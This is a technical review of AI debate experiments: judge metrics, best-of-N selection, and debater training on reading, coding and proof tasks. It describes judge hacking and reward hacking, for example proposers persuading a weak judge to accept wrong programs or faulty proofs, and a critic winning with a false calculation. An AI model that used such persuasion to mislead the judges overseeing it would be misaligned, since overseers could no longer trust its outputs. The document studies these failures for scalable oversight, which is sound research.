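|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selective | 70 of 80 | 10 of 20 | 80% | 0.375 | 0.69 |
| Accepts everything | 80 of 80 | 20 of 20 | 80% | 0 | 0.44 |

Kenton and colleagues (2026) chose MCC because it uses all four counts and falls whichever player is fooling the judge. A proposer that gets wrong answers accepted increases the false positives, and a critic that gets correct answers rejected increases the false negatives. They define reward hacking as a decline in the judge's MCC during training. Elasky and colleagues use macro-F1 because some protocols change how readily the judge agrees. Consultancy, for example, makes judges more likely to accept the proposer's answer. They also compute macro-F1 for the critic's decisions to agree or disagree, which puts critic and judge on the same scale.

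The choice of statistic can change a conclusion. In one of Elasky and colleagues' control experiments, a small judge heard two independent consultants instead of one. Its macro-F1 fell significantly, by 5.6 points (p = 0.003), but its accuracy fell by 2.4 points, which could have been noise (p = 0.087).

Neither statistic removes the problem entirely, because both still depend on how often the proposer is right. The selective judge accepts 87.5% of correct answers and 50% of wrong ones. If those rates stay fixed while the proposer goes from being right half the time to being right 95% of the time, judge accuracy rises from 69% to 86%, but MCC falls from 0.40 to 0.23. In the 2026 runs, proposer accuracy moved between roughly two thirds and three quarters, and over that range this judge's MCC would fall only from 0.41 to 0.39. In a run where the proposer became nearly perfect, however, a falling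 MCC would be weak evidence of hacking. Reporting the two acceptance rates alongside the summary statistic shows whether the judge's behavior has changed.

The two kinds of error may also do different amounts of harm. Elasky and colleagues argue that false positives are worse for training because they teach a model that flawed reasoning is rewarded, while a false negative only withholds a reward from a good answer. That is right when only the proposer is learning. If the critic is also learning, a false negative rewards the critic for a misleading objection, so the experimenter should track both kinds of error.

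### Floors and ceilings

An accuracy of 76% may be good or bad, depending on how accurate the judge would have been without the debate, so the baseline is the judge alone. When Khan and colleagues gave judges only the question and the two answers, models were right 48% of the time and people 60%. The models' near-chance score also suggests that they did not remember the stories from training. If they had, there would have been no real information gap between them and the debaters.

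When the judge can see all the material, judging "alone" could mean solving the problem itself or assessing the proposer's answer without hearing any arguments. Elasky and colleagues run both. Solving the problem measures how hard the task is. Assessing the bare answer is closer to what an ordinary model judge does when it assigns rewards, so it is the better baseline for a proposer–critic debate.

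Researchers also have to compare debate with a baseline they have tried to make good. Elasky and colleagues removed four blocks of instructions from their judge's prompt, including one that told it to treat the proposer's defence as biased. With one pair of models, macro-F1 in consultancy rose from 0.69 to 0.77 while debate barely changed, so debate's advantage over consultancy shrank from 14.0 points to 7.3. If researchers take a majority vote over several verdicts in debate, they should give the judge alone the same number of votes.

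The ceiling depends on which quantity the experiment measures. For judge accuracy with a hidden text, it is the judge's score when it can read the text, which was 92.5% for Khan and colleagues' strongest model judge. For proposer accuracy, it is the result of training the same model on the true labels. Performance gap recovered places a protocol between the two ends:

performance gap recovered = (protocol − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

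With Khan and colleagues' model judges, debate reached 75.6%, so it recovered (75.6 − 48) / (92.5 − 48), or 62%, of the gap. Consultancy reached 54% and recovered 13%. On a larger set of questions, the researchers report about 60% for debate.

Kenton and colleagues (2026) report that debate training recovered 45% of the gap between floor and ceiling, but this figure measures something different from the 2024 one. It concerns the proposer's own answers, and its floor is a model trained with the same judge and no critic, whereas the 2024 floor was the judge's unaided guess. At their best points in training, the model without a critic was right 72.6% of the time, the debate-trained model 74.7%, and the model trained on true labels, which is the ceiling, 77.3%. The whole gap is under five points, so small errors change the recovered share a lot. At the lower end of debate's confidence interval,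 73.7%, the share would be 23%. The ceiling also came from a single training run. The researchers needed the answer key to find each model's best point, which a developer without one could not do, so the report should also give the score at the end of training.

Judges with full information are not always available, and without them the only baseline is the judge alone. In 2024, Kenton and colleagues thought that a large improvement over that baseline would be much stronger evidence for debate than a win over consultancy.

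### Calibration

Many judges give a probability along with a verdict, and that probability may be the reward in training. A judge is calibrated if its probabilities match how often it is right. For example, 70% of the verdicts it gives with 70% confidence should be right. Calibration is separate from accuracy. In debates with assigned sides, a judge that always answered 50% would be perfectly calibrated, but its answers wouldn't help identify the correct side.

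The Brier score reflects both a judge's accuracy and how well its confidence matches that accuracy. It is the average squared difference between the probability the judge assigned to an answer and the outcome, which is 1 if that answer was correct and 0 if not. Lower is better, and a judge that always says 50% scores 0.25. A judge that is right 70% of the time but always 90% confident also scores 0.25, because its confident mistakes add so much to the score. With 70% confidence, it would score 0.21.

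Khan and colleagues found that human judges had better Brier scores in debate than in consultancy and tended to be underconfident in debate. GPT-4-Turbo was overconfident under every protocol. Its verdict sometimes flipped when the two answers swapped places, while its confidence stayed above 98%. A judge like this is a poor source of rewards because it can give a debater almost the full reward for a win that depends on the order of the answers. Arnesen and colleagues avoided this problem by training their judge to give calibrated probabilities before training any debaters.

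Getting calibrated probabilities from people also takes some work. Khan and colleagues first showed their judges a running score based on a quadratic rule, under which honest probabilities earn the most on average. Many judges concluded that they could maximise it by always being as confident as possible, so the researchers removed the score and had the judges practise on an online calibration game.

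Calibration lets the experimenter set aside doubtful verdicts. When Khan and colleagues dropped human verdicts with less than 75% confidence, 65% of the questions remained and accuracy on them was 94%. Since accuracy over all questions was about 88%, the judges must have been right on roughly 77% of those dropped. The same filter helped less with the overconfident model judge, whose accuracy stayed fairly modest even on the verdicts it was surest of.

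## Testing by selecting the most persuasive of many samples

Best-of-N sampling draws N arguments from an unchanged model and keeps the most convincing one. It is the easiest way to optimize debaters for persuasiveness. By varying N, an experimenter can get several skill levels from one model and see whether judge accuracy rises or falls with skill before starting a training run.

### How selection applies pressure

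Khan and colleagues use GPT-4-Turbo as both the scoring model and the main judge, and it has no access to the story in either role. The two debaters write simultaneously, so the opponent's argument for the round does not exist yet during scoring. A program substitutes a stock sentence in which the opponent merely asserts that its answer is the best one. The scoring model then picks a winner, and the program records the probability it gave to the debater's answer.

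The researchers print two candidate arguments from a debate over whether a narrator regards a con man as a hero. One scored 99.98% and the other 95.4%. Both were scored against a stock sentence that makes no case, so even the rejected argument looked almost certain to win. These scores can rank arguments, but they poorly predict how the arguments would do against a real reply.

The strength of the selection follows from a formula that Arcadia Alignment uses. Take a pool of M arguments and rank them from 1 (least convincing) to M (most convincing). If best-of-N draws N arguments from the pool with replacement, it selects the argument of rank r with probability

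(r/M)^N − ((r − 1)/M)^N

The first term is the chance that no draw ranks above r, and the second subtracts the chance that every draw ranks below r. From a pool of 50, best-of-10 selects the top argument 18% of the time and one of the top five 65% of the time.

Best-of-N selection also can't make any argument more than N times as frequent as it was in the unchanged model. If a model uses a misleading trick once in 10,000 arguments, the trick will appear at most 16 times in 10,000 under best-of-16, however well it works on the judge. Reinforcement learning has no such limit, because each update starts from the model the last one produced. Judge hacking under best-of-N is therefore a serious warning, but its absence is only mildly reassuring.

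Arcadia Alignment gives a reason to expect best-of-N results to carry over in part to training. Earlier work by Gao and colleagues, on models without an opponent, found that accuracy and win rate follow a similar curve under best-of-N and reinforcement learning, but reinforcement learning goes further along it. On this view, the slope of the curve should stay the same after training, though its height won't. Arcadia Alignment adds that the correspondence is less straightforward with two players.

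Critique-and-refinement can produce arguments somewhat beyond what the debater would write unaided. A critic that has read the story writes several critiques of a draft, a scoring model picks the most helpful one, and the debater rewrites the draft. Khan and colleagues found that this made debaters more persuasive than the plain model but less persuasive than best-of-N did. With both methods using 16 model calls, best-of-4 with eight critiques (four drafts, eight critiques and four rewrites) did worse than best-of-16. They conclude that writing a useful critique is harder than recognising a good argument. Critics also made debaters concede more often, since a critic may ask the debater on the wrong side for evidence that the story does not contain.

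### Rising persuasiveness on hidden stories

The original result comes from Khan and colleagues' tournament on QuALITY and the self-play debates that followed it. The 20 debaters were versions of GPT-3.5-Turbo, Claude 1.3, Claude 2.1 and GPT-4-Turbo, with each argument selected from 1 to 32 samples and up to 16 critiques. Debaters were more persuasive when they defended the correct answer, and this advantage grew with their aggregate rating. Judge accuracy also rose with the rating, even though selection used only the scoring model's preferences and never the answer key.

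The curve also sloped upwards when Claude 2.1 and GPT-3.5-Turbo judged the same debates, even though the debaters had adapted only to GPT-4-Turbo, which had done all the scoring. GPT-4-Turbo was the most accurate judge at every level of debater skill.

The main comparison used GPT-4-Turbo with best-of-16 as the debater. Model judges were right 76% of the time with debate and 48% unaided, while human judges were right 88% of the time with debate and 60% unaided. The human figures come from 21 judges, who gave 953 verdicts on 47 questions. Debate beat consultancy both when the judges read a finished transcript (p = 0.001) and when they could question the models (p = 0.048). Judges were no more accurate when they could question the debaters than when they read a finished debate.

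In consultancy, unlike in debate, judges became less accurate as N rose. Consultants won more often, but those defending incorrect answers gained more than those defending correct ones. Khan and colleagues suggest that RLHF had already made the models good at arguing for correct answers and poor at arguing for incorrect ones, so selection could improve the incorrect arguments more by finding deceptive approaches that the models seldom used otherwise.

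Another reason may be that correct consultants had almost no room to improve. *Replicating Increased Truthfulness with AI Debate* (Fleming) reran the researchers' code on 40 questions, with GPT-4-Turbo in every role and no selection. The judge accepted 39 of the 40 correct consultants and 27 of the 40 incorrect ones, so correct consultants could gain at most one more verdict, while incorrect ones could gain 13. Under those conditions, almost anything that makes a consultant more convincing will lower accuracy. This effect is separate from the arithmetic that limits accuracy at high win rates.

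In the same rerun, before any selection, the judge was right on 33 of 40 questions (82.5%) after a debate and on 16 of 40 unaided. In consultancy it was right on 52 of 80, or 65%. (Fleming reports 57.5% because of an addition error.) The debate result is higher than the 76% that Khan and colleagues got with best-of-16, but the standard error on 40 questions is six percentage points, so the two results are compatible. The rerun suggests that the large gain over an unaided judge comes mainly from having a debate. Making the debaters more persuasive has a separate, smaller effect.

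### Selection or a better model?

The 20 debaters differ in their underlying model and in the selection applied on top of it. Only the selection resembles training a given model to win. Khan and colleagues report that the base model was the strongest indicator of persuasiveness, and their match results allow a rough estimate of how much each factor contributed. In the table, GPT-4-Turbo is the judge and each Elo gap is calculated from that match alone.

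| Match | Win rate of the first debater | Elo gap |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-Turbo, best-of-16 against plain | 77.4% | 214 |
| Claude 2.1, best-of-4 against plain | 59.9% | 70 |
| GPT-4-Turbo, best-of-16 against best-of-4 | 53.4% | 24 |
| GPT-4-Turbo, best-of-16 against best-of-8 | 50.4% | 3 |
| Plain GPT-4-Turbo against plain Claude 2.1 | 58.2% | 57 |
| Plain Claude 2.1 against GPT-3.5-Turbo, best-of-16 | 57.7% | 54 |

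Selection helped the weakest model, GPT-3.5-Turbo, the most, but with best-of-16 it still lost to plain Claude 2.1. Adding up the gaps puts plain GPT-4-Turbo about 325 points above plain GPT-3.5-Turbo. By the same method, best-of-16 added only about 70 points to GPT-4-Turbo. Most of the horizontal spread of the skill–accuracy curve therefore comes from using different models.

A better model reads the story more carefully and finds better quotations, which would help the judge even without pressure to be persuasive. The curve is therefore good evidence that more capable debaters produce more accurate verdicts on this task, but weaker evidence that pressure to persuade improves accuracy, which is what matters for debate training.

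Khan and colleagues provide some evidence about selection itself. In a second plot with only the best-of-N versions of Claude 2.1 and GPT-4-Turbo, accuracy still rose with win rate. This plot excludes the weakest model and the critique-based debaters, but it still combines two models, so some of the confound remains. Plotting a separate curve for each model would be a cleaner test and requires no new debates, so anyone auditing an experiment of this kind should ask for it.

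The tests with human judges suggest that accuracy depended more on the base model than on selection. Before the main experiment, which used best-of-16, the researchers ran seven pilots with GPT-4 debaters, ranging from no selection to best-of-4 with critique-and-refinement. Across these and the main experiment, accuracy in debates without judge questions stayed between 86% and 92%, with no clear sign that selection affected it. The questions, prompts and word limits changed between pilots, so a small effect could easily have gone unnoticed. When the researchers switched to debaters with much lower ratings, Claude 2.1 with best-of-4 and GPT-3.5-Turbo with best-of-16, human accuracy fell below that range.

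Selection stopped improving GPT-4-Turbo at around best-of-16, and the last rows of its matches suggest that the gains had nearly stopped by best-of-8. Khan and colleagues suggest that the plateau may have arisen because they sampled best-of-32 at a higher temperature, which makes outputs more varied and may have produced too many odd arguments. Whatever the cause, the experiment covers only a narrow range of optimisation for the strongest model. Kenton and colleagues (2024) also note that accuracy seems to rise less steeply among the stronger debaters in the published curve.

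When the researchers replaced GPT-4-Turbo as the scoring model with GPT-4-Base, a version of GPT-4 without chat training, GPT-4-Turbo's accuracy as judge fell and the link between debater skill and judge accuracy weakened. They plotted these results using the original debaters' skill ratings, so part of the weakening may come from inaccurate ratings. If the effect is real, the favourable curve depends on selecting for the preferences of the same judge that decides the debate. A developer who trains against a model judge and then relies on human verdicts would be in the less favourable position.

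### What the quotations contribute

Khan and colleagues tested how much verified quotations contribute to debate and consultancy. GPT-4-Turbo was the judge, and the debaters and consultants used best-of-16 sampling. They could write only arguments in one version, only quotations in another, and both in the standard version. Accuracy was lowest with arguments alone, since a model defending the incorrect answer could lie more easily. It was highest with quotations alone, well above the standard version. The researchers kept both arguments and quotations for the main experiments because people find such debates more natural to read.

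So the debaters' own prose made the judge less accurate on balance. This fits the quotation counts from the transcripts. Within each base model, debaters with best-of-N or critique-and-refinement used more verified quotations, and weaker debaters were more likely to invent quotations. The prompts tell the judge and scoring model to trust only verified quotations, so selection probably favours arguments that have them, and on most questions the story probably contains better quotations for the correct answer. Persuasiveness tracks truth here because the experimenters gave the judge one kind of evidence that debaters cannot fake.

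Khan and colleagues acknowledge that without checked quotations, a debater could make up an alternative story in which its answer is correct, and a judge who has not read the original could not tell. They expect useful forms of debate to need something similar, such as simulators for mathematics or experimental data for physics. It is not obvious what would serve this purpose for a question such as whether a research plan is sound.

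Debate is also supposed to work through rebuttal, but the stories barely test this. Model judges were most accurate after one or two rounds. With weaker judges such as GPT-3.5-Turbo, accuracy dropped markedly after the second round, which suggests that the debater arguing for the wrong answer gained more from the extra rounds. Kenton and colleagues also conclude from these results that if judges can settle the question from the opening speeches, the experiment reveals little about the value of pointing out an opponent's mistakes.

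The researchers read the transcripts of all 161 wrong human verdicts and labelled the causes, often more than one for each. In 67% of the wrongly judged debates, the debater on the correct side had chosen its quotations badly, often missing a line that would have settled the matter. In 26%, it had not properly answered its opponent. Only 25% involved a judge misreading the debate or overlooking evidence. On this task, the debaters caused more of the errors than the judges did, so better debaters should help.

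Khan and colleagues list two other limits. Their debaters' only advantage was information the judges lacked, and all the models had been through RLHF, which encourages honesty, so the results may not apply to a model that is trying to deceive. They call their evidence for the original hypothesis weak. Their title nevertheless states the result as a general rule, and readers objected when the paper appeared that "led" would have been more accurate than "leads". Arnesen and colleagues used the same dataset to examine whether the curve holds after actual training.

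### When the judge can see everything

Before settling on QuALITY, Khan and colleagues tried debate on ten other benchmarks, with GPT-4 as both debaters and judge. On nine of them, the judge did worse after a debate than GPT-4 did with the best ordinary prompting method. The exception was TruthfulQA, whose questions invite common misconceptions. On GPQA, a set of very hard science questions, the debaters seemed to know too little to make a persuasive case. The researchers also tried a weaker judge, Claude 2, with GPT-4 debaters. It did no better with the debates than without them, and they suspected that it could not weigh the arguments well enough.

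Another obstacle was that models often could not argue convincingly for a wrong answer to a factual or mathematical question. They conceded or pointed out the error they had planted, and prompting did not fix this. Because concessions inflate judge accuracy, datasets of such questions are a poor test of debate.

Kenton and colleagues extended the measurement to nine tasks. In three extractive tasks, only the debaters could read the article. In five closed tasks, the judge and debaters saw the same material. The last task added images. They built a skill–accuracy curve from five debaters: Gemma 7B, GPT-3.5, Gemini Pro 1.0, Gemini Pro 1.5, and Gemini Pro 1.5 with best-of-4. Gemini Pro 1.5 was the main judge. The ratings came from 512 sampled pairings.

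On the extractive tasks, higher-rated debaters led to higher judge accuracy, but the improvement was smaller and less consistent than in the earlier experiment. On the closed tasks, the five debaters had similar ratings and similar accuracy, so there was almost no trend. The researchers call the overall result weakly positive for debate and think the earlier finding may not generalise well beyond QuALITY.

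Best-of-4 raised Gemini Pro 1.5's rating but did not significantly raise judge accuracy. In full-length debates, reducing N from 4 to 1 also made little difference to accuracy. The researchers count this as a mildly negative sign because best-of-N is supposed to approximate training. Their version of best-of-N was weaker than the one Khan and colleagues used, in which a model identical to the main judge scored the arguments. Here, the debater model picked the most persuasive of its own four arguments. Four samples is also a small number, so the result doesn't show what stronger selection would do.

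Rating only opening speeches probably flattened the curves on the closed tasks, because no debater could answer another. When everyone sees the same material, a debater contributes mainly by exposing mistakes, and in these debates it could not respond to any its opponent made. The judge, Gemini Pro 1.5, was also at least as capable as every debater, so debate had no reasoning gap to bridge. Results were fairly similar with Gemini Pro 1.0 as judge, however, so the judge's capability is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

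Kenton and colleagues also read 24 debates that Gemini Pro 1.5 had judged wrongly, to see why judges err on closed tasks. Half were from TruthfulQA and half from PrOntoQA, a set of synthetic logic problems. On the logic problems, 11 of the 12 errors were mistakes in the judge's own reasoning, and the losing debater had often pointed out the flaw correctly. On TruthfulQA, half of the errors came from ambiguous questions. By contrast, Khan and colleagues found that most errors by human judges on QuALITY involved a poor performance by the debater on the correct side. A debater may gain little from making a valid objection more skilfully if the judge fails to follow it. This difference in errors could explain why skill mattered on the QuALITY stories and not on the logic problems, although 24 transcripts are too few to settle it.

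A later replication tested a reasoning gap directly, using GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems. The researchers generated wrong answers with wrong proofs for 100 problems, so each debate pitted a correct solution against an incorrect one. Seven models, from Llama 2 7B to Claude 3.5 Sonnet, debated each other in a round-robin, and four models judged. Judges were not consistently more accurate with debate than without help, and were only slightly more accurate with debate than with consultancy. More persuasive debaters did not make judges more accurate.

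These debates also had a single turn, and the experimenters varied skill by changing models, not by selecting among samples. Judges also seemed to favour debaters from their own model family. GPT-3.5 Turbo sided most often with the GPT-3.5 Turbo debater, and Llama 2 7B with Llama 2 13B. Both GPT judges ranked the Llama 2 7B debater last, but neither Llama judge did. If the ratings partly reflect this preference, they are a noisy measure of skill, and the noise can hide a real trend. The replication therefore agrees with Kenton and colleagues but shares the main weakness of their test.

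### Selecting the proposer, the critic and the rebuttal

Arcadia Alignment applied selection to the proposer–critic format and measured proposer accuracy. The 28 questions included ten programming problems from LiveCodeBench. The rest were ARC-AGI-1 puzzles, which ask for the rule that turns one coloured grid into another, and miniF2F theorems to be proved in the proof language Lean. A computer can check the answers to all three types. The main debater was Claude Sonnet 4.6, and the researchers kept only questions that it had solved in one to four of its eight attempts. The main judge was Qwen3.6-35B, a weaker open-weight model.

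For each question, Sonnet wrote 50 solutions, 50 critiques of each solution and 20 rebuttals to each critique. The judge read each exchange and said whether the solution was correct, answering "yes" or "no". The proposer's score was the probability of "yes" divided by the combined probability of "yes" and "no".

Selection then works backwards from the end of the debate. In the version with a critic and no rebuttal, the program ranks each solution's critiques by the judge's score and weights them using the best-of-N formula, with the ranking reversed so that the critiques that hurt the solution most get the most weight. The weighted average of the scores is the solution's value against a best-of-N critic. The program then ranks the solutions by these values and applies best-of-N again, this time in the proposer's favour. Proposer accuracy is the probability that the selected solution is correct.

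Suppose, using invented numbers, that a judge who reads only the solutions scores a wrong program 0.8 and a right one 0.6. Picking the program with the higher score selects the wrong one. When the judge also reads one of three critiques of each program, its scores become 0.7, 0.6 and 0.1 for the wrong program, and 0.6, 0.5 and 0.4 for the right one, depending on the critique. If the critique is picked at random, the average scores are 0.47 and 0.50, so the right program wins narrowly. If the critic always uses its most damaging critique, the scores are 0.1 and 0.4, so the right program still wins, by a wider margin.

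This design improves on the earlier experiments because each solution faces real critiques during selection, rather than a stock sentence or no opponent. The experimenter can also adjust the selection pressure on the proposer and critic separately, after all the text has been generated.

On the programming problems, when the proposer was selected against the judge alone, it won more often but was right less often as the number of samples, N, went from 1 to 20. This judge hacking appeared with no training and fairly few samples. On the ARC puzzles, the same selection raised proposer accuracy by about 20 percentage points. A weak judge can therefore be a good guide on one task and a misleading one on another, even when the proposer's win rate rises on both.

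Adding a critic reversed the decline on the programming problems. The proposer's win rate fell and its accuracy rose, as also happened on the Lean theorems. A rebuttal round raised accuracy further on programming and ARC. On Lean, it lowered accuracy and raised the proposer's win rate, perhaps because the proposer used the rebuttal to persuade the judge to accept faulty proofs.

To check whether the extra rounds helped merely by adding more text, the researchers removed the other players and gave the proposer a thinking budget as long as the longest debate. Debate still did better on programming and ARC, but the extra thinking did better on Lean. Letting the judge reason before it answered made little difference on programming, except that it raised accuracy when the proposer had no critic.

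Selecting the critic or the rebuttal as well as the proposer added no detectable benefit. A fixed critic told to attack the solution and never concede did about as well as a selected one. This fits poorly with the theory of debate, which relies on two players improving against each other. Arcadia Alignment suggests that the questions may have been too easy, or that selection on the proposer was too mild to require a stronger critic. The measurement also gets noisier as selection pressure grows, because the result depends on fewer samples from the pool. The bootstrap intervals on programming were too wide to tell a small benefit from none.

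The unselected critic was also stronger than it would be in a typical training run, because its value for each solution is an average over 50 critiques instead of the judge's response to one. A follow-up analysis of the same data found that using extra critiques to average out the judge's noise had a large effect, while using them to find the most damaging critique had very little, except on programming problems with a rebuttal round. The finding that a fixed critic is enough may therefore hold only when its value is averaged over many critiques.

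On five of the ten programming problems, selecting the most persuasive critique made the critic better at finding an input that makes the program fail, and accuracy rose. On another problem, even the best critiques contained no working counterexample, and selecting among them lowered accuracy.

In one transcript, a program was supposed to compute the expected length of a random walk that visits every point of a star-shaped network. The proposer had guessed a formula that fits the single example in the question. In a weak critique, the critic tested the case of two arms of length one, calculated 6 steps by hand, and found that the formula also gives 6, which left the judge 59% sure that the program was right. In a strong critique, the critic tested the same case, calculated 4, and claimed to have found a counterexample, and the judge's confidence fell to zero.

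Both critiques are wrong. The walk takes one step to reach the first end point. Each attempt to reach the other then takes two steps and succeeds half the time, so reaching it takes four more steps on average, for a total of 5. The formula is still wrong, so the strong critique led the judge to the right verdict, but through a false calculation that the judge accepted. The same critique might well have led the judge to reject a correct program. Selection rewards the critic for whatever persuades the judge, including a miscalculation like this one.

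The sample is small, probably mainly because the debaters' text cost about $500 a question. With only ten programming problems, each one accounts for a tenth of the average. A second set of 30 questions, drawn at random from those that Sonnet solved some but not all of the time, gave the same general pattern, with a larger benefit from rebuttals on ARC. Sonnet also wrote without hidden reasoning to save money, so critics reasoned in front of the judge. They often raised and withdrew several flaws before reaching a real one, and by then the judge had reason to distrust them.

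Arcadia Alignment regards success under selection as necessary but not sufficient for success under reinforcement learning. I agree that it is not sufficient, because selection cannot reveal a trick that a model would learn to use on every question. Whether it is necessary is more doubtful. Selection can only pick out counterexamples that the critic already finds sometimes, and on at least one programming problem the samples contained none. A critic with room to reason and a reward for finding counterexamples might learn to find them, and a protocol that looked useless under best-of-N could then work.

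## Testing by training advocates for assigned answers

Best-of-N selection limits how common a rare argument can become. Training removes that limit because it changes the model's weights, the numerical parameters that determine what it writes. The simplest training experiments still assign debaters a side, as the selection experiments do.

### Drawing the curve from one training run

Training makes a speech more probable if it raised a fixed judge's confidence in the debater's side and less probable if it lowered that confidence. The experimenter saves checkpoints during training, then runs the tournament and the self-play debates on questions not used in training.

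Every point on the resulting skill–accuracy curve comes from the same original model. This removes the main weakness of Khan and colleagues' curve, where much of the spread in skill came from comparing different models. But neighbouring checkpoints share most of their training, so ten points on one curve are much weaker evidence than ten separately trained debaters.

### Anthropic's attempt in 2023

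In an autumn 2023 progress update from Anthropic, Ansh Radhakrishnan describes an early experiment of this kind. In the company's earlier attempts, models had ignored their opponents and could not sustain several rounds of argument, so he had each debater write a single opening argument without seeing the other's. The debaters, fine-tuned versions of Claude 2, argued about QuALITY stories hidden from the judge, and a program marked their quotations as verified or unverified. The experiment used 1,586 questions for training and 500 for validation.

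The reward was the difference between the judge's logits for the two answers. Logits are the raw scores that a model converts into probabilities, and their difference equals the logarithm of the odds. Raising the judge's confidence from 90% to 99% therefore earns about as much as raising it from 50% to 92%, so the debater still gains a lot by further persuading a judge it has already convinced.

Training raised the debaters' Elo ratings, and applying best-of-N to the trained debaters raised them further. Radhakrishnan read about 30 debates without knowing which model had written them, and thought the trained debater was learning to find the best evidence for its side. But when he plotted judge accuracy in self-play against debater Elo, he saw no strong effect.

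Judge accuracy did rise in this project, from 73.1% to 77.7%, when Radhakrishnan trained the judge on the correct answers. A "blind" judge that saw only the question and the two options stayed at about 67%, even after training on the same questions. The improvement shows that a judge can learn to read debates better, but it doesn't show whether debaters trained only to win lead a fixed judge to the truth.

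Radhakrishnan thought the curve was flat because models of the time were not capable enough, and he doubted that the result should count much against debate. The update does not test this explanation, and its figures suggest two others. Before any judge training, reading the debate raised accuracy only about six points above the blind judge's, so the arguments had little influence on accuracy. Also, with 500 questions, the standard error of one accuracy figure is about two percentage points, which could easily hide a small upward trend.

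### Training a small debater in two stages

Arnesen and colleagues started from Llama 3 8B, an open-weight model with eight billion parameters, and used a version that could read a whole story at once. They kept QuALITY but let the debaters speak twice. Both debaters wrote their opening speeches at the same time, and each wrote a second speech after reading both openings.

The first stage was supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate examples. Of the 2,574 debate speeches, 564 came from human debaters in the study by Michael and colleagues. The rest came from Khan and colleagues' strongest debater, GPT-4-Turbo with best-of-32 sampling. About 1,700 instruction-following examples kept the model from forgetting how to follow prompts.

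The second stage was a variant of Direct Preference Optimization (DPO). DPO takes two responses to the same prompt and trains the model to prefer the better one. The standard version records only which response won, which discards the judge's confidence. Arnesen and colleagues used it to set a target for how strongly the model should prefer speech 0 over speech 1:

target preference = σ(7r₀ − 7r₁), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

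Here r₀ and r₁ are the judge's expected confidence in the debater's side after each speech. If the two speeches leave the judge at 80% and 60%, the target is 80%. If they leave the judge at 55% and 50%, the target is only 59%, whereas standard DPO would treat both pairs as outright wins. The model's actual preference depends on how far training has moved it from a reference model:

model's preference = σ(0.5 × [log(π(y₀)/π_ref(y₀)) − log(π(y₁)/π_ref(y₁))])

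In this formula, π(y) is the probability that the current model writes speech y, and π_ref(y) is the probability under the reference model. To match the 80% target exactly, training would have to make the ratio of the first speech's probability to the second's about 16 times what it was under the reference model. For the 59% target, it would only have to double that ratio. The size of the change therefore depends on the size of the judge's reaction, and the formula keeps the debater fairly close to where it started.

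Comparing two speeches requires debates that differ in only one speech, which the researchers produced by branching. In the first turn, one debater, the target, writes two speeches and its opponent writes one. Each of the target's speeches starts its own version of the debate, and in the second turn the target writes two speeches in each version. This gives four complete transcripts and three pairs of speeches to compare. Suppose the judge's final confidence in the target is 70% and 50% in the two transcripts that share the first opening, and 60% and 20% in the two that share the second. The openings then get scores of 60% and 40%, the averages of their branches, and each second speech's score is the judge's final confidence in its own transcript.

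Arnesen and colleagues collected 7,512 pairs in this way from 1,252 questions and trained on them. They then collected another 7,512 from the improved model and trained again on all the pairs, starting over from the supervised model. They tested other rewards in a trial run. The debater trained on the judge's plain confidence beat the one trained on logits, which Anthropic had used, in 58% of debates.

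### The judge

Arnesen and colleagues used GPT-4-Turbo as the judge, fine-tuning it to give calibrated probabilities and then keeping it fixed. Without fine-tuning, it agreed with a lone consultant 72% of the time, although the consultant was right only half the time. Such an agreeable judge would have made consultancy look worse than it needs to.

The judge was fine-tuned on 851 debates and 760 consultancies, along with the verdicts and confidence levels that human judges had given in earlier studies. It therefore learned to imitate people who had not read the stories, and roughly one in ten of their verdicts was wrong. This training is closer to a realistic oversight setting than that of Anthropic's judge, which learned from the correct answers. People who had not read the stories might still react differently to the trained debaters. Carro and colleagues found that human and model judges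 can respond to the same debates in opposite ways.

### A large gain in winning and a small one in accuracy

The test used 433 questions from the hard half of QuALITY, excluding any that shared a story with the training transcripts. The implied win rate rose from 31% to 67%, while judge accuracy in self-play rose by 4 percentage points. The rise in accuracy was statistically significant both on questions the supervised model would have answered correctly and on those it would have answered incorrectly, so easy questions do not account for all of it.

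Four points on 433 questions is about 17 verdicts. Even if all 17 changed in the right direction, they could not produce the reported p-value of below one in a million, so the test must use more than one verdict per question. Repeated debates on the same questions give little evidence about how the trend would look on new ones. A second debater, trained separately for one-turn debates, showed the same upward trend, which is more reassuring.

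The gains in judge accuracy and debater skill can both be expressed in Elo points. Accuracy averaged 77% over all checkpoints. If it rose from about 75% to 79%, the correct-side advantage grew by about 40 Elo points, while the aggregate rating grew by 262. Taken at face value, training added about 280 points to the debater's skill at defending correct answers and about 240 to its skill at defending wrong ones. Both figures are probably too high, because Arnesen and colleagues award one win per question after averaging the judge's confidence over both side assignments, which tends to exaggerate differences in skill. The 40-point gap doesn't have this problem because it comes from the accuracy figures. So most of what the debater learned helped it defend either answer, and the judge's accuracy rose because the debater improved somewhat more at defending correct answers.

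Consultants trained in the same way also learned to win more often. The judge accepted the supervised consultant 36% of the time and the fully trained one about 50%, but its accuracy stayed at 68%. These figures imply that acceptance rose by 14 points both for correct consultants, from about 54% to 68%, and for incorrect ones, from about 18% to 32%. In consultancy, high win rates force accuracy down by arithmetic alone, but no consultant here won more than about half the time. This flat accuracy curve is therefore more informative than the falling one that Khan and colleagues found, where the strongest consultants persuaded an agreeable judge more than 90% of the time.

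### Three versions of consultancy

In debate, unlike in ordinary consultancy, the judge hears a case for both answers, compares the cases side by side, and reads replies. To separate the effects of these differences, Arnesen and colleagues added two baselines, using the same consultant model throughout.

In single consultancy, the ordinary form, the judge reads one consultant arguing for one answer. In ensembled consultancy, the judge reads a consultant for each answer in separate sittings, and the experimenter combines the two judgments. If the judge is 70% confident in the consultant for answer A and 60% confident in the consultant for answer B, the verdict is A, even though the judge would have accepted either one alone. Comparing the two judgments cancels the judge's general tendency to agree. In double consultancy, the judge reads both cases together, but neither consultant has seen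 the other's speeches.

| Protocol | All questions | Supervised model picks the right answer | Supervised model picks the wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single consultancy | 68% | 73.5% | 56.7% |
| Ensembled consultancy | 72% | 79.2% | 59.3% |
| Double consultancy | 75% | 82.2% | 62.0% |
| Debate | 77% | 82.5% | 65.7% |

The accuracies are averages over the training checkpoints. Debate beat single consultancy by nine points, and double consultancy recovered seven of them even though its consultants don't respond to each other. Hearing both cases raised accuracy by about four points, and comparing them directly added another three. Debate's remaining two-point lead over double consultancy reflects both rebuttal and the difference between training against an opponent and training alone. The gap came almost entirely from questions the supervised model got wrong, where debate led by 3.7 points.

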